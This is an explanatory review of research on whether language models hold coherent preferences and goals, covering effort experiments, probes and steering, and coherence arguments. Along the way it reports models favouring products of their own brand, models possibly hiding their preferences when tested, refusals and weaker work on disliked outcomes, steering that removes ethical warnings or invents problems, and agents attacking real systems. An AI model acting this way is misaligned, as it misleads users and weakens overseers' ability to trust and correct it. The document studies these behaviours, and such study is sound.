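Telling the models to try hard also made their reports on technical failures about 66 words longer, while a high-ranked outcome added less than two words. The judges tended to favour longer reports, so some of the improvement from the instruction may be due to length.

Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the outcomes were too similar in value to make a difference. If so, pairs with a larger gap in fitted utility should have shown a larger advantage, but there was no reliable trend. Even an offer to save 1,000 lives didn't produce better writing than a prompt that offered nothing.

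The win rate was highest, at 57.3 per cent, among the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps. The researchers attribute this to the policy proposals, where models seemed to write worse for the policies they ranked lowest. When the outcome was harmful, such as funding for bioweapons research, models sometimes refused the task, and what they did write was also shorter and worse on average. A model's dislikes may therefore affect its work more than its likes do.

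### Why the prize might have made no difference

A model may not believe that a sponsor will save a thousand lives in return for a good essay. Zhou and Ackerman reply that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same competition prompts and did change the writing. This shows that the models noticed the stated outcomes, but not that they believed them. Developers train models not to help with things like bioweapons, so a mention of one might disrupt the writing even if the model thinks the sponsor is imaginary. Runs in which the models reasoned before writing provide better evidence. The researchers report that this reasoning seldom showed suspicion and much more often treated the offer as real, yet the high-ranked outcomes still made no difference to the writing.

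The models clearly had room to improve on the writing tasks, since telling them to try hard made their writing better. This counts against the explanation that the high-ranked outcomes made little difference because the models were already doing their best. When the researchers compared the high-ranked outcomes directly with the prompt that the instruction to try hard had easily beaten, the high-ranked outcomes won only 48.6 per cent of the time. On standard tests of mathematics and programming, however, telling models to try hard didn't raise their scores, so we can learn little from the fact that high-ranked outcomes didn't raise them either.

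The models could also have realised that they were being tested. Most of the prompts called the exercise an evaluation, and a model that knows this might try to write equally well in every case. It could also hide its preferences on purpose, just by writing as usual. The researchers doubt that these models are sophisticated enough to do that, but a behavioural experiment can't rule it out, and the doubt will be harder to justify for more capable models.

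Because of the cost, Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the strongest models available. The result held for all seven models they did test, which ranged from the small Qwen3.5 9B to much larger open models such as Kimi K2.5. But if motivation of this kind appears only in more capable systems, this experiment would have missed it.

The hardest objection to answer is that a good assistant shouldn't respond to such offers at all. We would think badly of a translator who worked harder for clients whose charities she liked. Developers train assistants to do the work they are given, whoever benefits, and this training might keep a model's preferences from affecting its writing without removing them. A model whose preferences don't affect its work would produce the same results as a model with no preferences. The two might behave differently when their instructions leave a decision up to them.

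Professional fairness would explain why the models tried equally hard in every case, but not why they didn't try as hard as they could. A translator who believed a thousand lives depended on one job would surely check it again, even if she then gave her other clients the same care. So these models either didn't believe the offer or didn't care about it in the way their rankings might suggest. Either way, a high fitted utility does not by itself mean that a model will work harder for an outcome whenever a prompt offers it.

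### Advice

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences which look misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern. That conclusion is premature if the preferences influence what a model tells people to do, which their experiment didn't test.

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) note that worries about misaligned AI presuppose consistent preferences that influence behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, they test for this influence. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

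A model's ranking of outcomes is more likely to match its donation advice than to affect how well it translates. A user who asks where to donate is asking almost the same question as a researcher who asks which outcome is better, so whatever produces one answer is likely to produce the other. A preference could improve a translation only by influencing work that has nothing to do with the outcome.

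Some evidence points the other way. *Value Leakage* (2026) investigates whether a model's own values shape its answers without the user being told. It also reports that how long models persist in a multi-step agentic task depends on who will receive a donation if they succeed. This looks much more like motivation than biased advice does. Models could be keeping going for recipients they favour, or giving up early on recipients they dislike. Giving up early would resemble the refusals that Slama and colleagues studied and the poor writing that Zhou and Ackerman saw with harmful outcomes. A comparison with a task that benefits nobody in particular would help distinguish the two explanations.

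Models can also give advice that favours themselves. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to help with three decisions presented as real. The models rated a job candidate who had praised one AI model and dismissed another, security software that ran on one of those models, and the safety of a medical chatbot that also ran on one of them. The prompt told each model which AI it was, sometimes falsely. These are GPT-4o's average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 7, for the comparisons between GPT and Gemini.

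| Decision | Told it is ChatGPT: GPT option | Told it is ChatGPT: Gemini option | Told it is Gemini: GPT option | Told it is Gemini: Gemini option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job candidate | 5.17 | 4.98 | 5.05 | 5.12 |
| Security software | 5.74 | 5.62 | 5.60 | 5.88 |
| Medical chatbot | 4.77 | 4.61 | 4.57 | 5.12 |

In each row, GPT-4o gave the higher rating to the option associated with the AI it had been told it was. Across both models and all comparisons, this happened reliably in 20 of 24 tests. The differences were usually less than a quarter of a point, but the ratings varied so little that the favoured option had a 65.6 per cent chance of getting the higher rating. Telling the models to be neutral and unbiased had almost no effect.

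Changing the model's name in a single line of the prompt can reverse its advice, so its preference can't just be an accurate judgement about which product is better. In a word-association task, GPT-4o showed no preference for its own name when the prompt didn't say which model it was. Once told that it was ChatGPT, it paired that name with the positive words, and the competitor's name with the negative ones, more than 90 per cent of the time. It even favoured a fictional model called Kingo when told that it was Kingo. Lehr and colleagues argue that this is more than role-playing, because telling the model to be unbiased didn't remove the preference. But a character can be biased without intending to be, so role-playing could still explain the result.

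A user can't reliably find such a bias by asking the model for its reasons. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software packages, each described by four features such as safety and durability. A simple formula fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4 per cent of new ones, but the feature a model named as most important was also the most important in the formula only 61 per cent of the time. The models' explanations may be somewhat better than this suggests, because the formula will sometimes be wrong about what drove a choice. Changing the product's name and asking the model to choose again is still a better test, because it doesn't depend on the explanation.

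### Bias and motivation

A model's ranking of outcomes could bias its advice when a question comes up without motivating it to bring about the outcomes it prefers, for example by trying harder, persisting for longer or planning several steps ahead. There is fairly good evidence that models' preferences bias their advice, but much weaker evidence that those preferences motivate effort. Zhou and Ackerman's result is evidence against motivation, while *Value Leakage*'s result on persistence is evidence for it.

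Levine's thermostat suggests a way to tell them apart. Suppose a hospital suspects that an assistant favours medical software that runs on the assistant's own model, and therefore removes all the product names. If the assistant is only biased, its ratings should become even-handed, because no name identifies the product it favours. If it is trying to increase its developer's sales, it might search the technical details for clues, or bring up its developer's product in another conversation. None of these experiments blocked a model's usual way of favouring an outcome and then checked whether it found another, so they provide very little evidence about planning.

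The distinction affects what users and developers should do. Hiding names or comparing several models' answers can reduce a bias, but a system pursuing an outcome might work around these measures. A bias can still do a great deal of harm without the assistant planning anything. If thousands of hospitals ask the same assistant which software to buy, a small bias in its ratings could shift a lot of money and leave some patients with a worse product.

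An AI agent does not need a utility function over all outcomes to pursue a goal harmfully. METR's August 2026 report, for example, describes agents that attacked real systems while pursuing a single task's objective.

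## What has been found inside the models

Researchers often can't tell from a model's behaviour whether it is pursuing an outcome or only following a habit, so they have also examined what the network computes before it answers. If many of a model's choices depend on a single internal score, as in the lifesaving system, researchers should be able to read that score from the activations and change the choices by changing the score.

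### How probes, steering and ablation work

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers. In Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the list has 5,376 entries. A linear probe turns the list into a predicted utility:

predicted utility = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b,

where the x's are activations, the w's are weights and b is a constant. Suppose there were only two activations, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of 0.5. A task that produced activations of 1 and 0.4 would have a predicted utility of 2 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 2.1.

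Researchers train a probe on options whose utilities they have already fitted to the model's choices. They show the model one option at a time, record the activations at a chosen layer and token, and adjust the probe's weights until its predictions are close to the fitted utilities. Because a probe has enough weights to fit noise, researchers penalise large weights and test the probe on options they left out of training.

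An accurate probe shows that information about the utilities is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. For example, a model might always pick the task with the shorter description, in a collection where the mathematics problems happen to be short. A probe that detects mathematics would predict this model's choices well, even though the subject of a task has no influence on them.

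Testing whether the model uses the information a probe finds requires changing the activations. The probe's weights define a direction, which is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the activations. Steering adds a multiple of this pattern while the model reads the prompt. Ablation removes any of the pattern already there. If the activations are 3 and 4 and the direction is (1, 0), steering by 2 gives 5 and 4, while ablation gives 0 and 4. Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, treat steering as a test of whether a direction is sufficient to change a choice, and ablation as a test of whether it is necessary.

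Both tests can mislead. A large push may take the activations far outside their normal range, where the model's response is weak evidence of how it usually works. Researchers check for this by pushing equally hard in random directions. Ablation may have no effect only because the network holds the same information somewhere else.

### Probes for the fitted utilities

Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility, and used the predictions to work out which of two outcomes the model would choose. The probes were more accurate in larger models, where they came close to the accuracy of utilities fitted directly to the choices. This is a fairly demanding test, because the direct fit has separate numbers for every outcome, whereas a probe computes them all from one set of weights.

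Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the models contain representations of utility, but the trend has other possible explanations. Larger models make more consistent choices, which are easier for any method to predict. They also represent the content of a description in more detail, so a probe could be combining facts, such as whether anyone dies and how many people benefit, that the model itself never combines into a single score.

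### Valuing a task or describing it

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tried to rule out this kind of explanation. They distinguish evaluative representations, which encode how favourable something is to the model in its current context, from descriptive ones, which encode properties the thing has regardless. Representing an ice cream as good is evaluative, while representing it as cold is descriptive. They looked for a direction that predicts the model's preferences, gives a different reading when those preferences change, and alters the model's choices when they steer along it.

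The researchers had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, a much larger open model from Alibaba, repeatedly choose which of two tasks to complete. The 6,000 tasks included real users' requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. After fitting utilities to the choices, the researchers trained a probe on 4,000 tasks, used 1,000 to set the penalty on large weights and tested the probe on the remaining 1,000. On the test tasks, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the fitted utilities was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

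A probe that only recognised popular subjects should fail on a subject it had never seen. When Gilg and colleagues left each of 14 topics out of training in turn, the correlations fell only slightly, to 0.83 and 0.87. The probes also did better than a text encoder, a separate network that turns a passage into numbers summarising its content. An earlier write-up of the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, used a different encoder, which reached only 0.35 on left-out topics, compared with 0.82 for the probe on Gemma. However, a probe on Gemma before post-training still reached 0.63. Much of the information therefore exists before the network is trained to be an assistant, perhaps as descriptive features that correlate with what assistants later prefer.

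A more convincing control keeps the task the same and changes what the model prefers. The researchers added instructions such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese", and compared the change in the probe's score for each task with the change in how often Gemma chose it. For tasks about the subject named in the instruction, the correlation between the two changes was about 0.95. For tasks that combined two subjects, such as a mathematics problem about cheese, it was still 0.86 to 0.88, including when the prompt praised one subject and disparaged the other. The researchers also gave the models ten-sentence biographies that differed in one sentence, which stated a love or a dislike of some interest. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen, the task matching that interest had the largest change in score out of 50 tasks.

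When a task about cheese follows praise for cheese, a probe might detect only that descriptive pattern, without the model valuing anything. To address this, Gilg and colleagues compared 500 harmful tasks with harmless versions on the same subjects. With Gemma as the ordinary assistant, the probe scored the harmful tasks 4.52 points lower on average than the harmless ones. When the prompt gave Gemma an evil persona, the probe scored them 1.15 points higher. A probe on the text encoder, fitted to the same utilities and given the same conversations, scored the harmful tasks lower in both cases.

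This is good evidence that Gemma's activations contain something the text encoder misses, but the reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only at the end of a response that carried out the task. The gap shrank without reversing at the end of the user's message in Gemma and in both places in Qwen. In a similar test with true and false statements, the encoder's scores did reverse when the prompt instructed the model to lie, so a text encoder can sometimes track a change of preference too.

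### Steering the choice

Gilg and colleagues then steered Gemma while it read a pair of tasks, adding the probe's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from the tokens of the other. At layer 23 of 62, steering at 6 per cent of the activations' usual size made the chance of choosing a task about 1 per cent in one direction and about 99 per cent in the other. Steering was about as effective when one task was harmful and the other harmless, and random directions had no effect. The researchers selected this range of strengths after seeing the results, so the figures may slightly overstate the effect.

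The earlier write-up reported a much weaker effect. Steering shifted the probability of a choice by about 17 per cent, and only for pairs on which Gemma was already undecided. Those experiments used a probe from layer 31, where the utilities were easiest to read. In the later experiments, steering worked best between layers 17 and 26, which probably explains most of the improvement. Evidently, a preference can be easiest to read at a layer where changing it no longer has much effect.

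Another experiment suggests that Gemma assesses the tasks as it reads them, stores a choice at the end of the user's message, and then acts on it. The researchers ran a pair of tasks in one order, copied the activations at the token that ends the message, and pasted them into a run with the tasks in the opposite order. Copying every layer reversed Gemma's choice in 57 per cent of cases. Copying a single layer reversed it more than half the time between layers 28 and 34, and almost never at layer 35 or beyond. Part of what Gemma stores is just the position of the chosen task. In a smaller set of cases, copying reversed 84 per cent of choices when the tasks were the same in both runs, and still reversed 31 per cent when both tasks were replaced with unrelated ones.

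Ablating the direction had far less effect than steering with it. When the researchers removed it from Gemma's activations, 98 to 99 per cent of choices stayed the same, even at layer 23. The direction is therefore sufficient to change choices but not necessary for making them. Gilg and colleagues think the network probably spreads the computation over many directions. They also allow that one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a part of the activations to matter, but this is hard to reconcile with their control, in which removing a single random direction changed between 4 and 25 per cent of choices.

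The same method barely worked on Qwen, although Qwen's utilities were easier to read.

| Test | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with utilities of new tasks | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Correlation on topics left out of training | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Task matching a changed sentence ranked first | 36 of 40 | 26 of 28 |
| Change in the chance of choosing a task, steering up instead of down | 94 points | 6 points |

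The steering test on Qwen used only ten pairs of tasks, and steering much more strongly didn't help. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Other researchers have found such models harder to steer, so a different method might succeed. So far, the evidence that a valuation drives task choices comes from Gemma. In Qwen, the researchers have shown only that they can read a valuation from the model.

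### One direction, several personas

Gilg and colleagues prompted Gemma to adopt six personas besides its default assistant: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and Damien Kross, an evil character who enjoys cruelty. They fitted separate utilities to each persona's choices, then tried to predict those utilities with the probe trained on the assistant.

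If this probe detected only what the assistant would like, it should predict another persona's utilities no better than the assistant's own utilities do. It predicted them better for every persona. For Kross, the assistant's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with his, while the probe's predictions from the activations Gemma produced as Kross had a correlation of +0.24. The researchers also trained a probe on each of the other personas and tested it on all the rest. In all 42 combinations, the probe predicted the tested persona's utilities better than the training persona's utilities did.

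The assistant's direction also steered every persona, moving the chance of choosing a task from about 5 to about 95 per cent on average across the six. It could make Kross choose a harmless task over a harmful one, which is evidence against the idea that steering just makes Gemma follow its persona prompt more closely. When the researchers asked Kross open questions about himself, steering upwards raised the average rating of how evil his answers were from 3.1 to 4.9. The assistant's rating stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale.

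The natural interpretation is that Gemma's personas share some machinery for valuing things, while the persona determines what Gemma values. A request for a threatening message gets a low score when Gemma plays the assistant and a higher one when it plays Kross. Raising the score makes either persona more likely to accept the request. Even after finding this machinery, one needs to know which persona the model is playing to predict what it will favour. Gilg and colleagues looked for signs of a persona-independent set of preferences beneath the others and found none. In particular, the probes' errors were no more biased towards the assistant's preferences than towards those of several other personas.

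The sharing is only partial. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in Kross's utilities. In tests among the six non-default personas, a probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the utilities of the persona it was applied to, but 0.67 with those of the persona it had been trained on. The result for Kross has also changed between versions of the research. In the earlier write-up, the predictions of the assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.16 with his utilities, although those of a probe trained on another villain reached 0.68.

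It is also unclear whether personas share this machinery when developers train them into the weights. On Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on the ordinary model beat the comparison of utilities for all eleven characters that other researchers had created by further training. But when Gilg and colleagues trained a sadist into Qwen-3.5-122B, the assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe correlated at 0.05 with the assistant's. Gilg and colleagues suggest that larger models may keep their personas' preferences more separate. It may also matter whether a character comes from training or from a prompt.

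### Pain, pleasure and emotion

Bianco and Shiller looked for a more specific kind of valuation in Gemma-2-9B, an older and smaller relative of Gemma-3. They told the model to choose 1, 2 or 3 and to maximise its points, which equalled the number it chose. In some versions they added that choosing 3 would bring "a momentary feeling of pain", and in others that choosing 2 would bring pleasure.

When the prompt offered neither pain nor pleasure, the model always chose 3. When 3 came with pain, the model almost never chose it, whether the pain was "extremely mild" or "excruciating". The model chose 2 about 98 per cent of the time when the prompt rated the pleasure as a number, but only once in 400 answers when the prompt described it in words. If the model were weighing pleasure against points, its choice should not depend so heavily on whether the prompt gives the pleasure as a number or in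 words.

Bianco and Shiller's probes separated the pain prompts from the pleasure prompts perfectly, even in the first layers. This shows little, because the researchers tested the probes on the same prompts they trained them on. The prompts also contained the word "pain" or "pleasure", which should be enough to tell them apart. Yet when the researchers tried a method that only counted words, it scored 0.74 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), which seems too low for such an easy task.

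Steering had a modest effect. Without steering, the model's average scores for the two digits implied about a 78 per cent chance of choosing 2 over 3. A very large push towards pleasure at layer 15 raised this to 90 per cent, and an equal push towards pain lowered it to 42 per cent. Small pushes did almost nothing, and at layer 13 the effects were reversed. Ablation lowered the figure only from 78 to about 75 per cent. Replacing all the activations at that point with the average for pain prompts, or for pleasure prompts, changed nothing. The direction can influence the choice, but the model doesn't seem to depend on it. Bianco and Shiller examined only the first 16 of 42 layers, so there may be a more important direction in a later layer.

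*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), from Anthropic, studies a larger commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. As Gilg and colleagues describe it, the researchers identified 171 directions, each for a different emotion, by comparing the model's average activations on stories about those emotions. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, report that these directions predict the model's preferences and causally influence them. The directions came from stories and were never fitted to choices, whereas a utility probe is trained on choices and picks up anything correlated with them. The emotion directions' influence on preferences is therefore better evidence of a real connection, though a model could learn from human writing that people avoid what frightens them without being afraid of anything itself.

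Berg and Kaiser tested whether a positive or negative state can affect a choice without leaving any trace in the text. They had each model write twelve short passages about two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. They then ran the finished text through the model again, steering it in a positive or negative direction only during the passages about one zone. Finally, they turned steering off and asked the model to choose which zone to continue in.

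The text was the same in every condition, and only the model's cache differed. The cache stores intermediate results from the text so far, which the model uses as it writes. In five of the seven models, more positive steering made the zone more attractive. One of the two exceptions was Gemma-3-27B, the model whose task choices Gilg and colleagues had easily controlled. The models' predictions of what a stranger would choose shifted by about as much as their own choices, even though the stranger had never visited either zone. This suggests that the steering made the zone seem good or bad in general, rather than giving the model a memory of how it had felt there.

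### Do internal measures predict better than choices?

In one comparison, the probe predicted Gemma's choices under new prompts better than Gemma's earlier choices did. In the earlier write-up on Gemma, the researchers fitted new utilities to choices made under prompts about cheese, cats and other subjects. These utilities had a correlation of only 0.11 with those from the default persona. The probe, which the researchers had trained before writing any of these prompts, had a correlation of 0.63 with the new utilities and correctly predicted 66 per cent of choices between pairs of tasks.

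A behaviourist can reply that this comparison is unfair. The probe uses activations that Gemma produces after processing the new prompt, while the old utilities contain no information about that prompt. Anyone who had read "You hate cheese" would also have changed their forecast. The researchers could also have learned what the model would choose by asking it, as they did to check the probe. The probe saves time because it scores tasks one by one instead of comparing them in pairs, but that doesn't show it can predict anything that further choices couldn't reveal.

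A fairer comparison would give both methods the new prompt. The comparison with the text encoder comes close, because the encoder received the same conversations as the probe and was trained on the same utilities. The probe detected the evil persona's preference for harmful tasks, but the encoder did not. This is a success for the internal measure, though only for one persona in one model.

Berg and Kaiser's result seems a harder case for the behaviourist. The transcripts were identical, so nobody could have predicted from them which zone the models would choose. But the researchers had altered the caches. In ordinary use, the model computes the cache from the text, so anyone who can run the model on the same text can observe what it chooses.

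An internal measure would be most valuable when developers can't run the model first, or when the model might behave differently because it is being tested. None of these experiments covered such a case. Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to act as a sadist, and it chose the harmful task 78 per cent of the time, so a simple test of behaviour would have exposed it. But a developer who relied on the assistant's old probe would have learned almost nothing about the model's new preferences.

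Steering gives the realist better support. The direction that Gilg and colleagues found from task choices also affected other behaviour. Steering Gemma upwards along it raised compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 per cent. In another test, the prompt asked for help with routine business, such as an email, and sometimes contained a real ethical problem, such as a tip about an unannounced acquisition. Steering upwards on the problematic passage suppressed the warning Gemma would otherwise give. In harmless versions of the prompt, steering downwards on the matching passage made Gemma raise invented problems 49 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent when the researchers steered on a neutral passage.

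A list of task choices would not have suggested that one change could affect all these behaviours together. But the experiments show what happens when researchers steer the activations. They don't show that the probe's reading without steering predicts which problems Gemma will mention, or how it will act in situations unlike those used to train the probe. Nobody has yet shown that an internal measure predicts a new kind of action better than a behavioural forecast made with the same information.

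### What a goal would add

A valuation that causes choices is not by itself a goal. An agent with the goal of solving mathematics problems would ask for them when nobody offered any, hurry through a poem to get back to them, and look for a new source if the supply ran out. Gemma's direction, by contrast, scores tasks the model has already been given. The earlier write-up therefore describes evaluative representations as only one part of agency. This might help explain how a model can rank outcomes consistently and still write no better when a high-ranked outcome is at stake.

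An agent carrying out a plan also has to judge whether the plan is working. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a direction in Qwen3-8B's activations that seems to track this judgement. They used conversations in which a model has to guess a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and compared activations just before and after the point where a paragraph satisfies the rule. On competition mathematics, readings along this direction fell just before the model abandoned an approach. Steering upwards along it made the model change course less often, and steering downwards made it do so more often.

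This is a different kind of value from the one Gilg and colleagues measured. When Jiang and colleagues raised the reading for an option in the user's message, the model was no more likely to choose it. The direction seems to reflect confidence in the current approach, not how desirable an outcome is. A planning agent would need both and have to connect them, so that it kept trying longer when more was at stake.

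Jiang and colleagues did find a different kind of connection. They trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit". The preferred word then had the highest reading among the options in 36 per cent of trials, up from 21 per cent. When some of these copies had to use their preferred word in a programming task, they wrote shorter code with fewer comments, as the original model did when steered upwards. So the preference had made the models more confident about unrelated work, though it gave them no reason to do that work better.

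Berg and Kaiser come closest to showing a model acting for the sake of an internal state. They gave OLMo-2-32B, an open model, a tool for adding or removing steering, without telling it what the steering did. The model regularly removed negative steering, more often at higher doses and significantly more often than it removed steering in random directions. It showed no matching tendency to give itself positive steering. However, removing something unpleasant with a tool supplied for that purpose takes very little planning. It would be better evidence of a goal if a model revised a plan of several steps after researchers changed how much it valued a distant outcome.

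## Whether training and competition push AI systems toward coherence

Coherence arguments describe consistent preferences, but they also give a reason why an AI system might develop them. Inconsistency leads to losses, so the system, its developers or its competitors will tend to eliminate it. If this pressure made larger models more consistent, we should expect the trend to continue, but if something else did, the trend may stop when that cause no longer applies.

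### A pressure toward coherence

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts Shah's point that some utility function fits any behaviour. She replies that whether an agent is coherent depends on what it wants, not only on how it behaves. Two couples might each be sitting in a parked car. The first couple is happy to sit there. The second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument and drive off.

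Similarly, suppose an assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The owner now pays $6 a week and can't attend the classes. Some utility function ranks this sequence of purchases highest. But if the assistant wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, it has wasted a dollar a week by its own standards and has a reason to change.

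Grace describes three ways in which such waste could make systems more coherent. An agent might correct its own preferences, its developers or their training process might correct them, or less wasteful agents might outcompete others. On a page for AI Impacts, Grace also lists what an agent needs in order to correct itself. It has to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to make fixing it a priority, treat the loss as a reason to become coherent, and be able to change its preferences. An agent could fail any of these conditions. People still make Allais's choices, so the pressure can evidently be weak.

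Grace also guesses that agents under this pressure will become more goal-directed. An agent that values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a fixed rate, such as twelve, which lets it waste less and get more of what it wanted. It is much less likely to start wanting some peculiar sequence of trades, as Shah's construction would allow.

This forecast is plausible for an agent that already wants something. But a system with only habits loses nothing by its own standards when it acts inconsistently, so the argument requires what AI Impacts calls "some minimal initial level of goal-directedness". The argument can be used to predict what will happen to a language model's goals if the model has any, but not to show that the model has goals.

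### Other explanations for consistent answers

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models answer more consistently. The pressure Grace describes would produce this trend, but there is no sign that developers trained these models to avoid money pumps, and a model loses nothing by answering hypothetical questions inconsistently. At least three other explanations fit the trend.

Larger models may simply reproduce the ranking implied by their shared training text more accurately. This would also explain why capable models have similar utilities. The pressure toward coherence that Grace describes can't explain that similarity, because two models can both be consistent and still rank outcomes differently.

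More capable models also misread fewer questions, so their answers would be less noisy even if their preferences were no more stable.

The remaining explanation is that post-training teaches a model to play a single persona. Before post-training, a model can continue a text in the voice of almost anyone, so its answers may mix the preferences of many characters. There is some evidence that personas affect consistency. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment by Wen in which giving models roles such as "biotechnology expert" made their spending choices substantially less consistent.

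Researchers could compare these explanations by testing models of several sizes before and after post-training. If consistency rises with size even before post-training, the single persona can't be the whole explanation. They could look for Grace's pressure directly by training two copies of a model on the same tasks and penalizing cyclic choices in only one.

The best evidence that training can remove inconsistency as a by-product comes from forecasting. Andrews, Chandak and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward models for forecasting real events well. The models' forecasts became harder to exploit with combinations of bets, although the training didn't target consistency. However, the true probabilities are consistent with one another, so forecasts that move closer to them will usually become more consistent too. Preferences have no equivalent target. Rewarding a model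 for correct code might stop it from wasting effort while programming, without affecting how it compares a museum with a hospital.

### Asking a model to remove its cycles

In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) tested whether models would want to correct their own preferences. They used Dominion, a game in which players build a deck by acquiring cards. They showed GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both now old models, a state of the game and asked which of two cards each model would rather have. They repeated this for every pair in 50 random sets of six cards, then asked each model whether it wanted to keep or remove particular cycles in its choices.

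GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. It also chose to remove them every time under all six wordings of the question, while GPT-3.5-turbo did not. Half the wordings were about keeping the cycle and half were about removing it, so GPT-4 could not have done this by always answering "yes".

The result is only weak evidence that models would correct themselves, because the researchers had already found the cycles for them. GPT-4 also didn't have to change anything after saying that it would. Dominion has a clear objective, so a cycle among its cards looks like a mistake about how to win. A player who is glad to correct such a mistake may not want to resolve a conflict between privacy and truthfulness. A more informative test would check whether a model notices a cycle during a long task and whether its later choices change.

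Lucassen and colleagues worry about what else a model might revise. Solving a long problem often requires reconsidering the plan. If a model's good behaviour depends on preferences that it would reject on reflection, then getting better at reconsidering could make it less safe. They acknowledge that GPT-4 may instead be approaching preferences that are both stable and safe, since it had fewer cycles than its predecessor and seemed no less obedient.

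### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They divided a model's error into squared bias, which measures how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance, which measures how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance.

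Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has an average squared error of 4, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 half the time has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance, so its error-incoherence is 1.

Variance has little to do with the expected utility axioms. An agent that always picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea has no variance in its choices, but it violates transitivity.

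The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, all released in 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence was higher on questions that required longer reasoning. Question difficulty wasn't the only reason, because among answers to the same question, those with longer reasoning also had higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was about the same.

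Long reasoning may be a result of a model getting lost rather than the cause of its erratic answers. Allowing more reasoning slightly lowered error-incoherence in all the models except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also lowered it, but an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't average over other attempts.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, although the rise was noisy. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise without behaviour becoming more erratic. For example, a small model with a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4 has an error-incoherence of 40 per cent. A larger model with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2 has an error-incoherence of 67 per cent, even though its variance is half as large.

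Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. But they note that their tasks had well-specified objectives, and they worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, bias will come to dominate as models become more capable. The experiment is therefore evidence against assuming that capable systems make only systematic mistakes, but it gives little reassurance about systems whose training rewards the wrong behaviour.

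### Training for consistency

Developers could also train for coherence deliberately. Andrews proposes a penalty based on Afriat's theorem, which concerns purchases made at known prices with a limited budget. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires preferences over every lottery, whereas Afriat's applies to any finite list of purchases. It states that some utility function explains the purchases if and only if they satisfy the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. (The theorem assumes that the buyer always wants more of something.)

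Buying one basket when another was affordable reveals that the buyer ranks the first at least as high as the second. If the second cost less than the whole budget, the buyer must strictly prefer the first. The axiom forbids any loop of such comparisons that includes a strict preference. Two purchases are enough to violate it:

| Day | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
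|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | $10 | $8 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | $10 | $8 |

On each day, the shopper could have bought the other day's basket and had $2 left, so her choices imply that she prefers Monday's basket to Tuesday's and Tuesday's to Monday's. No single utility function can represent both preferences. If she had bought each basket on the other day, she would have got the same food for $16 instead of $20.

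Andrews measures the size of a violation with an index based on how far the budgets must shrink before the contradiction disappears. Here, once each budget is just under $8, the shopper can't afford the other basket, so the index is 0.8 and the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. A developer could generate thousands of such shopping problems, calculate the penalty from the model's answers, and train the model to reduce it, without anyone having to label the right answers.

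Andrews doesn't report any experiments with this method. Simple shopping problems may also leave little to improve. In a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, which he cites, GPT-3.5 already scored above 0.997 on average with only two goods. He suggests using more goods and describing the same problem in different words, so that a model is also penalized if rewording changes its choice.

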